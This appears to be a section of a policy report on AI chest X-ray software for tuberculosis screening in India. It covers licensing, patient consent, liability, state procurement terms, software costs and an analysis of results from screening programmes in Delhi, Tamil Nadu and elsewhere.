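ICMR's best argument for not needing a licence is that it does not sell DeepCXR, since much of the guidance is about marketing and "commercialization". But the guidance also describes the manufacturing licence as one "for sale or for distribution", and ICMR has distributed DeepCXR to several states. A test licence would not be enough, because it covers trials, evaluation, demonstrations and training, whereas health workers use DeepCXR to decide which patients need further tests.

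DeepCXR therefore probably needs a licence, although a court or CDSCO could decide otherwise. No public record appears to show whether it has one. Optimize IAS reports that the Central TB Division advised states to consider using DeepCXR, but neither that advice nor ICMR's own validation replaces a licence.

Requiring a licence would have practical benefits even if the law turned out not to make one mandatory. In its application, ICMR would have to state whether the tool is meant to find tuberculosis or any abnormal X-ray, which its published accuracy figures leave unclear. It would also have to describe who should use the tool, the limits of its results and how the tested version differs from the one in the field. Health workers in Telangana might then get clear instructions for scores between 30 and 70.

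A missed case is just as dangerous when the software is free. CDSCO and ICMR both come under the health ministry, so exempting ICMR's tool from the licence would also remove one of the few outside checks on a tool that ICMR built, tested and recommended. These reasons for requiring a licence hold despite the reasonable objections that ICMR is already accountable to the government and that a licence could delay a free tool in districts with no radiologist.

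### SAHI and BODH

On 17 February 2026, between the draft and final guidance, the government launched two national initiatives on AI in health. SAHI, the Strategy for AI in Healthcare for India, is a policy framework for adopting AI. BODH, the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI, is for testing models on health data without giving developers the data.

Neither a health-AI strategy nor benchmarking replaces a device licence. A strategy can guide states on choosing and using AI, but it cannot authorise a company to sell a device or exempt the company from the Rules. Benchmarking measures a model's performance on a particular dataset, while a licence also covers the company's quality system, labelling and duties after sale.

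In a test of this kind, as in FIND's evaluations for WHO, the operator runs the model where the X-rays and correct answers are stored. The operator releases only the results, so patients' images stay private.

A national platform could test AI products on Indian X-rays and make their results comparable. For tuberculosis, an obvious use would be to compare DeepCXR with qXR and Genki, preferably on X-rays from camps as well as hospitals and using laboratory results as the reference standard.

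BODH's launch is not evidence that any tuberculosis product has passed a test on it. A company that cites the platform should be able to name the version tested, the set of X-rays, the reference standard and the threshold.

CDSCO's device guidance gives public buyers more specific advice. It says that "procuring agencies" and health providers, as well as developers, should make sure that software can exchange data in standard formats, protects privacy and keeps auditable records. The records should link each result to the patient, the facility and the AI model. A state that follows this advice would know which software version scored each X-ray, which it needs to investigate a bad update.

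### Consent and patients' data

A person who agrees to an X-ray at a camp does not necessarily agree to a company keeping the image to train its next product. CDSCO says that health data should be collected, shared and used transparently and with consent, in line with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. It also refers developers to ICMR's 2023 ethics guidelines on AI in healthcare, whose principles include patient autonomy and data privacy. Unlike the Act, these guidelines are not a statute.

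The Act allows organisations to use personal data without consent for some purposes, including health services during an epidemic or another threat to public health. A state might argue that tuberculosis screening qualifies. That argument is much weaker for reusing the images to improve a commercial product, because the reuse does not help the person screened. Rules issued in November 2025 gave organisations 18 months to prepare for the Act's main duties.

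Camps should ask people about the two uses separately, in their own language, and still X-ray those who refuse the second. States should also know where the images go. If the software runs on a remote server, the company's licence application should show whether a cloud provider approved by the central government hosts it.

### Who is liable for a missed case

The man with diabetes in the earlier example might score below the threshold, go home without a sputum test and learn four months later that he has tuberculosis. CDSCO's guidance does not specify who should compensate him, so a court would probably have to apply the general law of negligence.

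Responsibility would depend on why the software missed him. The company might be at fault if an update was defective or if it had exaggerated the software's accuracy. The state might be responsible if it set the threshold carelessly or used the software on people it wasn't intended for. If the man had a cough and staff failed to collect sputum, as the programme's instructions require, they would be at fault whatever score the software gave.

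There may often be nobody to blame when the software misses a patient's tuberculosis. If everyone used it correctly and it caught 90% of cases, as promised, that patient would be one of the other 10%. A negligence claim would be difficult because the programme had accepted that the software would miss some cases. This is another reason for a public official to set the threshold and record why they chose it.

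CDSCO asks companies to state how much responsibility for clinical decisions remains with health professionals. A company has an interest in writing that a doctor always makes the final decision. That statement would be false at a camp with no doctor, where a low score ends the process. The state should either reject the statement before signing a contract or arrange for a doctor to make the decision.

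The man would also need evidence, including at least his score, the threshold and the software version used that day. Unless the programme keeps those records, neither he nor the state could tell whether the software missed his case because of a defective update or through ordinary error.

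## How the software is bought

The contract for the software partly determines whether a programme has those records. It can also settle which version the programme gets, who keeps the X-rays and what the supplier owes if the software performs badly. Few Indian purchase documents for tuberculosis software are easy to find in full. Two detailed ones, for Odisha and Meghalaya, show what buyers ask for, though they may not be typical of the country.

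### From central purchase to free supply

A central body can buy for many sites. The Indian Council of Medical Research (2023), for example, invited bids for 84 handheld X-ray machines. Central hospitals also buy for themselves. AIIMS Mangalagiri (2025), in Andhra Pradesh, sought a battery-operated X-ray machine with AI software.

States hold their own tenders. Odisha, in eastern India, sought 226 handheld machines with AI at the end of 2024. Tamil Nadu chose a rate contract, which fixes a price at which public institutions can order. The Tamilnadu Medical Services Corporation's *Online Tender for Fixing Rate Contract for Supply and Installation* (2026) was still open in April 2026. A city can also deal directly with a software company, as Chennai has with DeepTek.

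Odisha, Tamil Nadu and AIIMS Mangalagiri all asked for the software and the X-ray machine as one package. A single supplier delivers everything and has to fix whatever breaks, which helps a district with no computer staff. But the bidder is usually a maker or distributor of X-ray machines, so the state may have no contract with the company that wrote the software. Bundling isn't always technically necessary. According to The Global Fund's *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025), Fujifilm's portable machine works with any CAD product that accepts images in the standard medical format.

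Other programmes pay for screening as a service. Meghalaya leases complete units with staff. Alliance India seeks vendors, paid with Global Fund money, to provide both machines and technicians for screening in prisons (*Portable Hand-held X-Ray Screening Services for Tuberculosis Detection in Prison & OCS*).

Donors and charities also buy equipment. The Stop TB Partnership offers CAD software and portable X-ray machines through its Global Drug Facility catalogue. In India, the William J. Clinton Foundation's *Selection of Vendor(s) for Procurement and Installation of Complete Packages* covers handheld X-ray machines with a one-year warranty, and the non-profit organisation REACH sought a machine with AI for tuberculosis and other chest conditions. Large Indian companies, which must by law spend part of their profits on social projects, can pay for such equipment too. Donations save the state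 the purchase price, but someone still has to pay for repairs and software support after the warranty ends.

States get DeepCXR without buying it. This saves money and months of paperwork, but it also means there is no tender in which officials write down what they need and what happens if they don't get it. A state could still sign an agreement with ICMR that specifies the software version and requires notice of updates.

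### The purchasing rules

The General Financial Rules of 2017, which govern central government spending, require central ministries to use the Government e-Marketplace, an online portal, for goods available there. A buyer who wants to purchase outside the portal first generates a report on what it offers. AIIMS Mangalagiri listed such a report, valid for 30 days, in its tender for an X-ray machine with AI software.

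The portal can also run a reverse auction, in which sellers undercut one another. When Chacha Nehru Bal Chikitsalaya (2025), a children's hospital in Delhi, sought bids for general X-ray equipment, the rules eliminated the highest-priced bid before the auction. Reverse auctions work well for very similar goods but are riskier for CAD software, because a cheaper product may flag many more people for laboratory tests.

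India's 2017 Preference to Make in India order favours local suppliers. Terms used by SCTIMST, a medical institute in Kerala, define a Class 1 supplier as one with at least 50% local content and a Class 2 supplier as one with at least 20%. The Indian Council of Medical Research's standard clause gives preference to Class 1 suppliers in bids below INR 2 billion. Qure.ai and DeepTek are Indian, but a package containing their software might not qualify. One bidder in Odisha wrote that, to its knowledge, no one in India makes flat panel detectors, which capture the X-ray image.

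States have their own financial rules but sometimes adopt central ones. Odisha applied central rule 144(xi), which requires bidders from countries that share a land border with India to register with the authorities first. This could affect Infervision, the Chinese company behind InferRead, even though InferRead is on WHO's list. Odisha refused several bidders' requests to give preference to Indian products.

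The health ministry can standardise what central hospitals buy. Its *Circulation of approved Technical Specifications of 10 Medical equipment* advised these hospitals and the ministry's purchasing agency to follow approved specifications, including one for an AI-enabled X-ray unit. That unit was not specifically for tuberculosis, but the ministry could issue a specification for CAD software in the same way.

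### What Odisha and Meghalaya asked for

Odisha's terms come from the state National Health Mission's *Tender for Supply of Ultraportable Digital Hand Held X-Ray Machines* (2024) and its *Pre-bid Clarification / Amendment* (2025), which changed the tender after bidders asked questions. Meghalaya's terms come from *Selection of Service Provider from Empaneled Firms under Artificial Intelligence Category* (2024), issued by HLL Lifecare, a central government company. The state had hired HLL for door-to-door screening, and HLL was looking for a partner to do much of the work.

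| | Odisha | Meghalaya |
|---|---|---|
| WHO listing | Not required | Not required |
| CDSCO licence | Required for the "quoted model" | General duty to hold all necessary licences |
| Minimum accuracy | "More than 90%", undefined | None |
| Local validation | None | None, but training on "a huge Indian dataset" |
| Patients' data | No ownership clause | Partner gets anonymised images for research |
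| Updates | Free for three years | Continuous |
| Main penalties | 0.5% of the order per week of delay, up to 4% | Lower pay if a unit cannot take 60 X-rays a day |
| Winning bid | Lowest price | Largest share of revenue for HLL |

Both buyers could have used WHO's 2021 recommendation, which already called for outside validation. They could not have required products to be on WHO's list of six, because it only came out in June 2025.

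Odisha originally demanded "accuracy of more than 95%" for tuberculosis. Accuracy usually means the share of people classified correctly, which is a poor measure when few people are ill. At a camp where 0.5% of people have tuberculosis, software that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate, while a product that just met WHO's 2025 minimum of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would be 80% accurate. Even a product that exactly met WHO's optimum of 95% for both would have missed Odisha's original target, because its accuracy would be exactly 95%.

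One bidder suggested adding a minimum specificity of 85%, and Odisha also received a comment that WHO considered 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity enough. The state lowered the figure to 90% but still did not specify sensitivity or specificity. Bidders had to prove compliance by filling in a table with the brochure page that covered each requirement. Odisha was much stricter about the detector and asked for a certificate showing that the device could survive a one-metre fall.

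The licence clause has a similar gap. Odisha required a copy of the CDSCO licence for the "quoted model" but not a separate one for the software, so a bidder might submit only the X-ray machine's licence, which probably would not cover the software. One bidder proposed requiring ICMR approval, and the state replied that it needed no additional certifications.

Odisha also turned down a request for software that could connect to molecular testing machines. The connection could have made it easier to compare the software's scores with laboratory results. The request may have favoured a particular supplier, but the state could have asked for a standard data export that any supplier could provide.

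The penalties help ensure that the machines arrive and work. A supplier has 48 hours to repair a fault, after which the warranty is extended by twice the length of the breakdown. The state also holds 5% of the order's value as security. If the software missed many cases, the state could try to claim under the warranty, which covers "unsatisfactory performance". But the supplier could easily dispute the claim because there is no defined measure of accuracy.

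Meghalaya's contract covers 13 units at INR 350,000 per unit per month before tax. The fee covers, among other things, an X-ray machine, software, a radiographer, a laboratory technician, a motorcycle or scooter, and a radiologist's review of abnormal films. With tax, the total is INR 64.4 million a year, although HLL's price table lists a tenth of that. Each X-ray costs about INR 270 before tax if a unit takes 60 every weekday, and about INR 160 if it takes 100. The state pays the full amount even if it brings too few people to be X-rayed. The partner therefore has a financial reason to be able to take enough X-rays, but not to find more cases.

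HLL had already screened firms for its panel, so it would choose the bidder that offered it the most money. Bidders had to offer at least 10.5% of the revenue, or INR 36,750 per unit each month. A higher bid would leave the winning firm less to spend on staff and equipment.

The software terms are more worrying. HLL wanted further testing "only" for people whom the software classified as abnormal or likely to have tuberculosis. If staff followed this literally, someone with a long-standing cough and a normal X-ray result would not get a sputum test, contrary to the Central TB Division's instructions. HLL also wanted the partner to update and fine-tune the model continuously. Without a fixed version, the state would find it hard to apply earlier test results or keep a suitable threshold.

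The partner would keep its equipment at the end and could receive anonymised images with each patient's age and sex. These images can help researchers improve the software, but HLL does not mention patients' consent or offer the state anything in return, such as a lower price. It also does not list laboratory results among the shared data, and researchers would need those to find out which cases the software missed.

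### Paying by the scan or for a licence

The assessment by Saha and colleagues lists prices for the software alone. Qure.ai charged INR 25 for each X-ray that qXR read online, including training, support and maintenance. DeepTek sold a perpetual licence for Genki at INR 725,000 per X-ray machine. The often-used figure of INR 157,608 is the yearly cost of that licence over an assumed life of five years, apparently with 3% interest.

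The table below gives the total cost of the software for one X-ray machine over five years, assuming prices stay the same. It leaves out computers, internet access and printing. Genki's total includes INR 50,000 for installation and training, and INR 50,000 a year for optional maintenance from the second year.

| Five-year cost (INR) | 3,000 X-rays a year | 15,000 X-rays a year |
|---|---|---|
| qXR, online | 375,000 | 1,875,000 |
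| Genki, no server package | 975,000 | 975,000 |
| Genki, INR 60,000 server package | 1,275,000 | 1,275,000 |
| Genki, INR 110,000 server package | 1,525,000 | 1,525,000 |

qXR costs much less than Genki at about 12 X-rays each working day, but more than the most expensive Genki package at about 60. Genki becomes cheaper than qXR above 7,800 X-rays a year without a server package, and above 12,200 with the INR 110,000 package.

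A remote camp might not get qXR at the online price. Qure.ai quoted INR 300,000 before tax for an offline installation, but gave no breakdown. Saha and colleagues do not say whether this would replace the per-scan fee or be added to it. The company told them that no X-ray unit in India was using the offline version, so there was little experience to base a cost estimate on.

Paying per scan makes it easier for a programme to drop the software, because it has not paid for years of use in advance, but the cost rises with the number of scans. A perpetual licence makes extra scans free, but a manager who has just spent INR 725,000 on one may be reluctant to replace software that performs badly. The licence may not cover every new version, so a state should ask about this before paying.

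### Monitoring as an optional extra

Saha and colleagues list two server packages from DeepTek. The one at INR 60,000 a year per machine stores scans, records sputum results and provides analysis and dashboards. The one at INR 110,000 adds an image viewer and a system for radiologists to review films. It is also the only one listed with tools that track the software's real-world performance and any bias.

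The cheaper package could still be used for monitoring if the state can export its data. An analyst could then calculate what share of flagged people had a positive laboratory test, and compare districts or versions. A programme without an analyst would probably have to pay for the other package or go without this monitoring. Saha and colleagues mention a dashboard of programme figures for qXR but do not list any tracking of accuracy.

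A company that voluntarily includes monitoring is likely to lose a lowest-price tender. In a purchase with Odisha's three-year warranty, the INR 110,000 annual package would add INR 330,000 to the price of each machine, and a rival could leave it out and still meet every requirement. If the state makes monitoring compulsory, all bidders have to include it in their price.

An optional yearly fee is also easy to cut when money is short. The sites that keep paying may be better funded, with newer machines and better-trained staff, so their results could look better than those of the whole programme. The Genki price that Saha and colleagues reported to officials excluded both packages.

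Even if every site bought the package, the state would rely on a company to judge its own product and would still need sputum results from people with low scores. For 226 machines, the two packages differ in price by INR 11.3 million a year, enough to buy about 11,800 molecular tests at INR 960 each. A state that could afford either the package or the tests, but not both, might learn more by testing a random sample of people with low scores and analysing the results itself.

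### Naming a product or describing what it must do

A buyer that names a product and version knows which software it will get. The Delhi clinics, for instance, could rely on a study of qXR version 3 in patients like theirs, and staff would not have to learn a new system. But naming one product removes most of the pressure on price and shuts out better competitors, so purchasing rules generally favour open competition, with exceptions such as a product that only one company makes.

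HLL's request oddly mixes the two approaches. HLL invited offers from several AI firms, but its list of what the price covers includes "AI CHOCO", which is not one of the six products on WHO's list. A bidder with different software could not easily tell whether HLL would accept it.

Describing the required performance keeps competition open, but only if the buyer chooses the right measures and tests them. Odisha did neither in its accuracy clause, though it handled some of the hardware better. The state dropped a feature for removing bones from the image after bidders objected that it belonged to a particular company and that AI products were not trained on such images.

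Odisha also reserved the right to ask for a demonstration before opening the price bids. It could use the demonstration to run a blinded test like the one at Manipal, on 276 stored X-rays, the number WHO's toolkit would require at a sensitivity of about 90%. It could then exclude products that did clearly worse than it required and compare the prices of the rest.

Those prices should include the cost of the laboratory tests that each product would generate. If a machine takes 15,000 X-rays a year at a camp where 0.5% of people have tuberculosis, one extra percentage point of specificity avoids 149 tests. At INR 960 each, that saves INR 143,000 a year, nearly as much as the yearly cost of Genki's licence. A small sample can't reliably detect a one-point difference, but it can reveal the much larger gaps that researchers have found between products.

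### When the cheapest offer ties the state to one supplier

In Odisha, bidders had to quote a single price for the machine, software, training and warranty. The state therefore cannot tell how much it is paying for the software, or how much it would save by using DeepCXR instead. Bidders could list the software's price separately with almost no effort, and this would make the software easier to replace.

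The supplier must also keep spare parts available for six years, but it provides free software updates for only three. From the fourth year, the state could face unpredictable software costs for a machine that still works. Odisha has some protection on price because the supplier must match any lower price it gives another buyer for the same equipment, but only during the contract. A state could ask for the price of later updates in the original bid, when companies are still competing.

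Odisha's rules allow the state to give 30% of the order, or about 68 of the 226 machines, to the second-lowest bidder if that bidder matches the lowest price. Splitting the order gives the state another supplier if one fails and lets it compare two products in ordinary use. It could also leave neighbouring districts with different products, each needing its own threshold.

Minimum turnover requirements may keep small companies from competing. One bidder with an average turnover of INR 79 million asked Odisha to cut its minimum for manufacturers from INR 400 million to INR 50 million. The state cut it to INR 300 million. A high minimum reduces the risk that a supplier will go out of business during the warranty, but it also favours large hardware companies over small ones that may have good software. The Indian Council of Medical Research set a minimum of INR 45.5 million for its 84 machines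 and allowed exemptions for start-ups and small businesses.

Odisha's tender requires the workstation to handle images in DICOM, the standard medical format, which should help the state change software later. If staff save those images with the scores and laboratory results, the state can test a rival product on them before its next purchase. The tender does not require anyone to keep these records together.

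## What the screening programmes found

Once a state has its machines and software, officials mostly report the programme's yield, or how many cases it finds. Yield is usually given as cases per 100,000 people screened or as the number of people screened to find one case. Unlike sensitivity, it does not account for people with tuberculosis whom the software failed to flag.

Two screening camps can report the same yield even if one misses a much larger share of cases. For example, camps in two towns might each screen 10,000 people and find 40 with tuberculosis. If 44 of the people screened in the first town have the disease and 80 in the second, the first camp found 91% of them and the second found half.

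Yield also depends on who is screened. Hindustan Times' *Delhi launches TB screening drive in colleges* (2026) describes a drive at a women's college that X-rayed 1,594 people, identified 116 with suspected disease or an abnormal X-ray, and found five cases. That is one case for every 319 people, compared with one for every 192 in a recent programme in the city's slums. With only five cases, the college's true rate could be between about 0.1% and 0.7%, so the difference may be due to chance.

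Researchers in South Africa took sputum from all 979 people in a study of tuberculosis patients' households, which let them count the cases that X-rays missed, according to Lokmat Times' *Chest X-rays inadequate to detect asymptomatic TB among household contacts* (2025). They concluded that X-rays were inadequate for finding the disease in contacts without symptoms. No Indian screening programme described below took sputum from everyone.

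### The national campaign

The health ministry began a 100-day campaign in 347 high-priority districts on 7 December 2024, according to *TB Mukt Bharat Abhiyaan* (2026), the Central TB Division's guidance for a later round. The campaign grew to 455 districts and held more than 1.3 million camps before ending on 24 March 2025 (IANS's *100-day intensified campaign lays strong foundation to fight TB*). Health workers looked for people at higher risk, such as smokers, people who were over 60 or underweight, and people with diabetes or HIV. The government then extended the work to every district.

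A second 100-day campaign ran from March to early July 2026. It concentrated on 158,266 villages and city wards that an AI mapping tool had selected using more than 30 indicators, including local tuberculosis rates, anaemia and crowding. Of these, 26,722 were in Uttar Pradesh and 385 in Kerala. Staff were to offer an X-ray to everyone over 14 in these places, whatever their risk. By June, teams had held more than 170,000 camps and covered over 120,000 high-risk places and institutions (Indian Pharma Post's *Govt pushes for identifying every missing TB case*).

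Most of the early X-rays came from fixed facilities rather than the new handheld machines. According to the Central TB Division, the programme had taken 47.5 million X-rays by 30 December 2025, using 510 handheld units and more than 6,000 fixed facilities. Even if every handheld unit had taken 100 X-rays a day, the target for a camp, every day since the campaign began, they would have supplied fewer than 20 million. The 2026 round added more than 2,000 units with DeepCXR, but there appears to be no public count of how many of the campaign's X-rays were scored by any software.

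The growth in X-rays may also be partly due to a change in record-keeping. Officials said in June 2026 that X-ray screening had risen 34-fold since the campaign began. But the Central TB Division told hospitals that year to enter all routine chest X-rays in Ni-kshay, so X-rays they would have taken anyway could be counted as screening.

The number of people screened is even less reliable. The health minister put it at 281 million in June 2026 (Prokerala's *Health Minister JP Nadda calls for push towards a TB-free India* (2026)), but Jagran's *टीबी के खिलाफ भारत की बड़ी कामयाबी* (2026) gives the total to 8 November as "more than 250 million". A running total cannot fall, so officials must have counted in different ways. Many of these people answered questions about symptoms but had no X-ray.

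The case counts look impressive until one compares them with an ordinary year. India registered just over 2.6 million tuberculosis patients in 2024, according to PIB (2025). The table compares the official campaign totals with the number India would have registered in the same period at that pace:

| From 7 December 2024 to | Official count | At the 2024 pace | Without symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
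| 24 March 2025 | 719,000 | 770,000 | 285,000 (40%) |
| 30 December 2025 | 2,728,000 | 2,760,000 | 948,000 (35%) |
| 8 November 2026 | 4,864,000 | 4,990,000 | 1,497,000 (31%) |

The two columns are so close that the official totals probably include nearly every patient registered in India, even those who went to a private hospital with a cough. For the first campaign, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Union Health Minister Shri JP Nadda Inaugurates World TB Day 2025 Summit* (2025) states that the 719,000 were patients notified "across India". A month earlier, PIB had reported 510,000 patients nationally and 357,000 in the 455 campaign districts. Even the smaller figure probably includes many patients diagnosed at ordinary clinics.

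State figures show the same problem. *Uttar Pradesh Health Alert* (Banerjee, 2026) reports that in the first 77 days of the 2026 round, Uttar Pradesh took over 2.2 million X-rays and identified 143,000 patients, or one for every 15 X-rays. Delhi had taken 2.17 million X-rays and notified 175,000 patients by July 2026, or one for every 12, according to the news agency report *JP Nadda* (2026). At the yield of Delhi's own slum programme, that many X-rays would have found only about 11,000 cases, so most of the 175,000 patients must have come to hospitals and clinics because they felt ill.

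The camps could still have found some patients months earlier than a clinic would have, even if the total stayed level. The 1.5 million people without symptoms are better evidence of earlier detection, because many of them would not have sought care so soon. But some of their cases would have turned up on X-rays taken for other reasons. The published totals don't separate patients with a positive laboratory test from those doctors diagnosed on the X-ray alone, although under the guidance laboratory supervisors should review that split.

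### Nine months in Delhi's slums

A programme in Delhi's slums published figures for each step from the X-ray to the laboratory. The Delhi government ran it with the International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease, known as The Union, using 21 handheld X-ray machines (The Union's *Accelerating an end to TB in urban India*) and software from Qure.ai. Between July 2025 and March 2026, teams held 3,566 camps in 349 slum clusters and invited everyone aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms. Researchers from the organisations involved published their evaluation in the *Indian Journal of Tuberculosis* in August 2026. These are the results, from The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026):

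| Step | People | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| X-rayed | 168,568 | |
| Flagged by the software | 18,377 | 10.9% |
| Completed a molecular test | 16,866 | 91.7% |
| Confirmed tuberculosis | 877 | 5.2% |

The programme confirmed tuberculosis in 5.2% of its molecular tests, or about one in 19, which just meets WHO's 2025 target of 5%. Another 1,511 flagged people never completed a test. If tuberculosis was as common among them as among those tested, about 79 of them had it.

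These counts also give an estimate of specificity. The software flagged about 17,400 of the roughly 167,600 people without tuberculosis, so its specificity was close to 90%. The estimate barely changes if the software missed a few hundred cases, because they would be a tiny share of the people it did not flag. This specificity is far above the 35% measured among hospital patients in Manipal.

The software's sensitivity cannbe calculated from the published results, because they include no laboratory tests for the 150,191 people it did not flag. Each case of tuberculosis per 1,000 people in that group would mean about 150 missed patients, compared with 877 confirmed ones. The programme could have found nearly all the tuberculosis among the people it X-rayed, or only two thirds of it.

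The national prevalence survey is a poor check on how many cases the programme missed. The programme found 520 cases per 100,000 people, close to the survey's 534 per 100,000 in Delhi, but the survey's figure covers the whole city, and the programme chose slums because tuberculosis spreads more easily there. If the true rate in these clusters was 800 per 100,000, for example, the programme found only 65% of the cases among those it screened.

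The people who came may also have differed from their neighbours. The camps X-rayed about one in 11 of the clusters' estimated 1.83 million residents, an average of 47 people per camp. People worried about a cough have more reason to attend than people who feel well, which would raise the yield. Men who work during camp hours are less likely to come, which would lower the yield because tuberculosis is more common in men. Health officials therefore can't estimate the remaining cases by multiplying 520 per 100,000 by the slum population.

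### Ten districts in Tamil Nadu

Tamil Nadu's health department and DeepTek also tried to find out how accurate the software was in the field and whether districts that used it found more cases. DeepTek employees helped write the resulting paper, by Frederick and colleagues. It covers 56,739 people aged 15 and over whom mobile teams X-rayed in six districts between March 2023 and February 2024. The teams used version 3.4.2 of Genki with a threshold of 0.22. Fixing the threshold in advance was a strength of the study.

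Sensitivity was 92.5% and specificity 82.8%. These figures nominally meet both WHO's 2014 target for triage and its 2025 minimum for a screening test used alone. The software did less well in people over 75, with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 66%. Sensitivity was slightly lower in women than in men (90% against 93%), but women had fewer false positives.

The reference standard was a molecular or microscope test of sputum, but staff collected sputum only from people who were flagged by the software, had symptoms, or were chosen by a medical officer. In five of the six districts, the accuracy analysis includes 46,846 people, but staff collected only 16,337 samples. At least 30,500 people were apparently counted as free of tuberculosis without a sputum test.

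The published statistics imply about 290 confirmed cases, of which Genki missed about 22. Staff found those 22 only because the patients had symptoms or a doctor sent them for a test. A patient who felt well and whose X-ray scored below 0.22 would usually have counted as healthy. If one in 1,000 of the untested people had tuberculosis, sensitivity would fall to about 84%. The published sensitivity of 92.5% is better read as an upper estimate. The possible overestimate matters most for people without symptoms, whom X-ray screening is supposed to find.

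For the second question, the researchers compared five of the Genki districts with five where medical officers read the X-rays and decided who should give sputum:

| | Medical officers | Genki |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 44,775 | 54,410 |
| Sputum samples | 18,000 | 16,337 |
| Cases with a positive sputum test | 100 | 286 |
| Cases diagnosed by a doctor without one | 63 | 55 |
| X-rays per sputum-positive case | 448 | 190 |
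| Samples per sputum-positive case | 180 | 57 |

Frederick and colleagues emphasise that the Genki districts diagnosed 2.09 times as many people. Some of that difference came from taking 22% more X-rays. Per X-ray, the ratio was 1.72 for all diagnoses and 2.35 for sputum-positive ones. These differences are still large, and the Genki districts used fewer samples.

The differences may be too large for the software to explain. Per X-ray, the medical officers' districts found about 42% as many sputum-positive cases as the Genki districts, and they took sputum from 40% of the people they X-rayed. If tuberculosis had been equally common in both groups, and the laboratory tests equally good, the officers could have done about as well by choosing people at random. It is hard to believe that doctors who had the X-ray and knew the patient's symptoms did no better than that, especially since the study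 found that people with symptoms had about nine times the odds of a positive test.

A more likely explanation is that the districts differed in other ways. Tuberculosis may have been less common among the people who came to camps in the medical officers' districts. Laboratories there may have relied more on microscopes, which miss more cases than molecular tests. The paper doesn't report the mix of tests in each group, the results from before the software arrived, or how officials chose the districts. It also omits Pudukkottai, the sixth Genki district, from the comparison without giving a reason. With only five districts in each group, one or two unusual ones could change the result considerably.

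The study is good evidence that a large public programme can run CAD software in mobile units and find cases at a reasonable rate, but much weaker evidence that Genki doubled the number of cases found. Case counts for the same ten districts in the year before Genki was introduced would help test the second claim, and the health department probably has them.

### A third of the X-rays at a festival

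Vendors sometimes report how many X-rays their software flagged without giving any laboratory results. Qure.ai's software read chest X-rays at the Maha Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage festival held in Prayagraj in early 2025. The company reports in *Qure.ai Unveils ‘AI in Action’ Report at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the software flagged abnormalities in 36% of them, "enabling early identification and triage of presumptive TB cases". The press release does not give the number of X-rays, the threshold for flagging them, or how many people had a positive sputum test.

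The festival's rate is more than three times the 10.9% in Delhi's slums. This may be because "abnormal" includes enlarged hearts and old scars as well as signs of tuberculosis, or because the festival's clinics X-rayed people who were already ill. A very low threshold or poor images could also have produced many flags.

The 36% flag rate does not show whether the screening worked. Out of every 1,000 pilgrims X-rayed, 360 would have been flagged. If five of the 1,000 had tuberculosis, roughly the yield in Delhi's slums, at least 355 of those flagged would not have had the disease. If 100 had it, the 360 could include nearly all of them. An official would need to know how many flagged pilgrims took a test, and testing is hard to arrange when people go home to another state within days.

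In the same release, Qure.ai credits a partnership in Karnataka with finding over 6,400 tuberculosis cases on X-rays taken for other reasons. A count of cases is more useful than a count of flags, but readers cannot compare it with another programme's count without the number of X-rays or confirmatory tests.

### From the camp to the laboratory

Indian programmes have had practical problems with AI screening, separate from the accuracy of the software. In Nagpur, in central India, the non-profit health organisation PATH placed the AI software qXR in eight private X-ray laboratories. *Implementing a chest X-ray artificial intelligence tool to enhance tuberculosis screening* describes difficulties with installing the software, fitting it into the laboratories' routine, keeping it connected, and finding enough staff to interpret the results. PATH worked only with laboratories that already met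 the requirements for installation. A public programme can't be so selective, so it should expect more of these problems.

Software that runs offline on a laptop avoids some connection problems but still needs electricity. The Central TB Division tells medical officers to make sure the X-ray units, spare batteries and laptops are charged at the end of each day. It also expects camps to have a medical officer, nurse, laboratory technician and radiographer, largely on rotation from the nearest health facility. Each camp may take staff from a clinic that was already short of them, though districts can hire people on fixed-term contracts.

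Besides taking X-rays, those staff measure blood pressure, blood sugar and haemoglobin in the 2026 round, and they enter results daily in Ni-kshay and a separate portal for other diseases. Camp reports also go into online forms. CNA's *From coughs to X-rays* (2026) also describes how hard it is to fit AI into the routines of overstretched health workers. If a technician spends five minutes entering data after each X-ray, software that scores the film in a minute does little to shorten the queue.

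Sputum testing is the other common weak point. If a camp has no machine for molecular tests, someone must carry the samples to a laboratory. The guidance suggests couriers, motorcycle riders or municipal vans, extra laboratory shifts, and paying private laboratories when public ones fall behind.

Delhi's programme lost an unusually low 8.3% of flagged people before the test, while the Vietnamese programme lost about four in ten flagged people without symptoms. The Delhi researchers credit sputum collection at the camp, the existing transport network, and the choice of familiar venues such as schools and community halls. Community health workers known as ASHAs also encouraged residents to come. A field officer at The Union working in Telangana describes stigma as the real daily challenge.

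### What the software added

Diagnosing the 877 people in Delhi also required persuading them to come, taking X-rays, collecting sputum and running tests. How much the software contributed depends on what the programme would have done without it.

Most of the gain over asking about symptoms came from the X-ray, because a radiologist reading the same films could also have found many of the patients who felt well. Compared with testing everyone's sputum, the X-ray and software together avoided about 150,000 tests but may have missed some cases.

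The fairest comparison is with a radiologist reading the X-rays remotely. The Delhi camps produced about 615 films a day on average, which three or four radiologists could have read at 200 films each, so the programme could have run without software. The software's main advantage was probably speed. A result within minutes lets staff ask for sputum before the person leaves, while a reading that arrives the next day means finding that person again in a crowded slum. The software may therefore be part of the reason 91.7% completed testing, but nobody has measured how much it contributed. The case for software is much stronger for the national campaign, which would otherwise need hundreds of radiologists.

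The Nagpur programme comes closest to isolating what the software detects, because radiologists and qXR read X-rays of the same people. Informal health providers had referred 10,481 people with possible tuberculosis, and a radiologist or the software flagged 2,303 of them. The software raised the number of cases by about 15.8% by flagging patients whom the radiologists did not. This effect is much smaller and more believable than the one in Tamil Nadu.

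The software worked in addition to a radiologist, so it could only add cases, and a second radiologist might also have added some. The 15.8% doesn't show what would happen if the software replaced the radiologist, which is how most camps would use it. It also doesn't include the cost of testing the extra people.

Science Chronicle reports that in Mumbai, qXR raised the share of molecular tests that were positive by 18–27%, and that one in four people it flagged in a mobile van had tuberculosis. In Delhi, one in 19 of those tested did. A higher threshold for flagging people in Mumbai, or sicker people at the van, could explain the difference, so the Mumbai software was not necessarily better.

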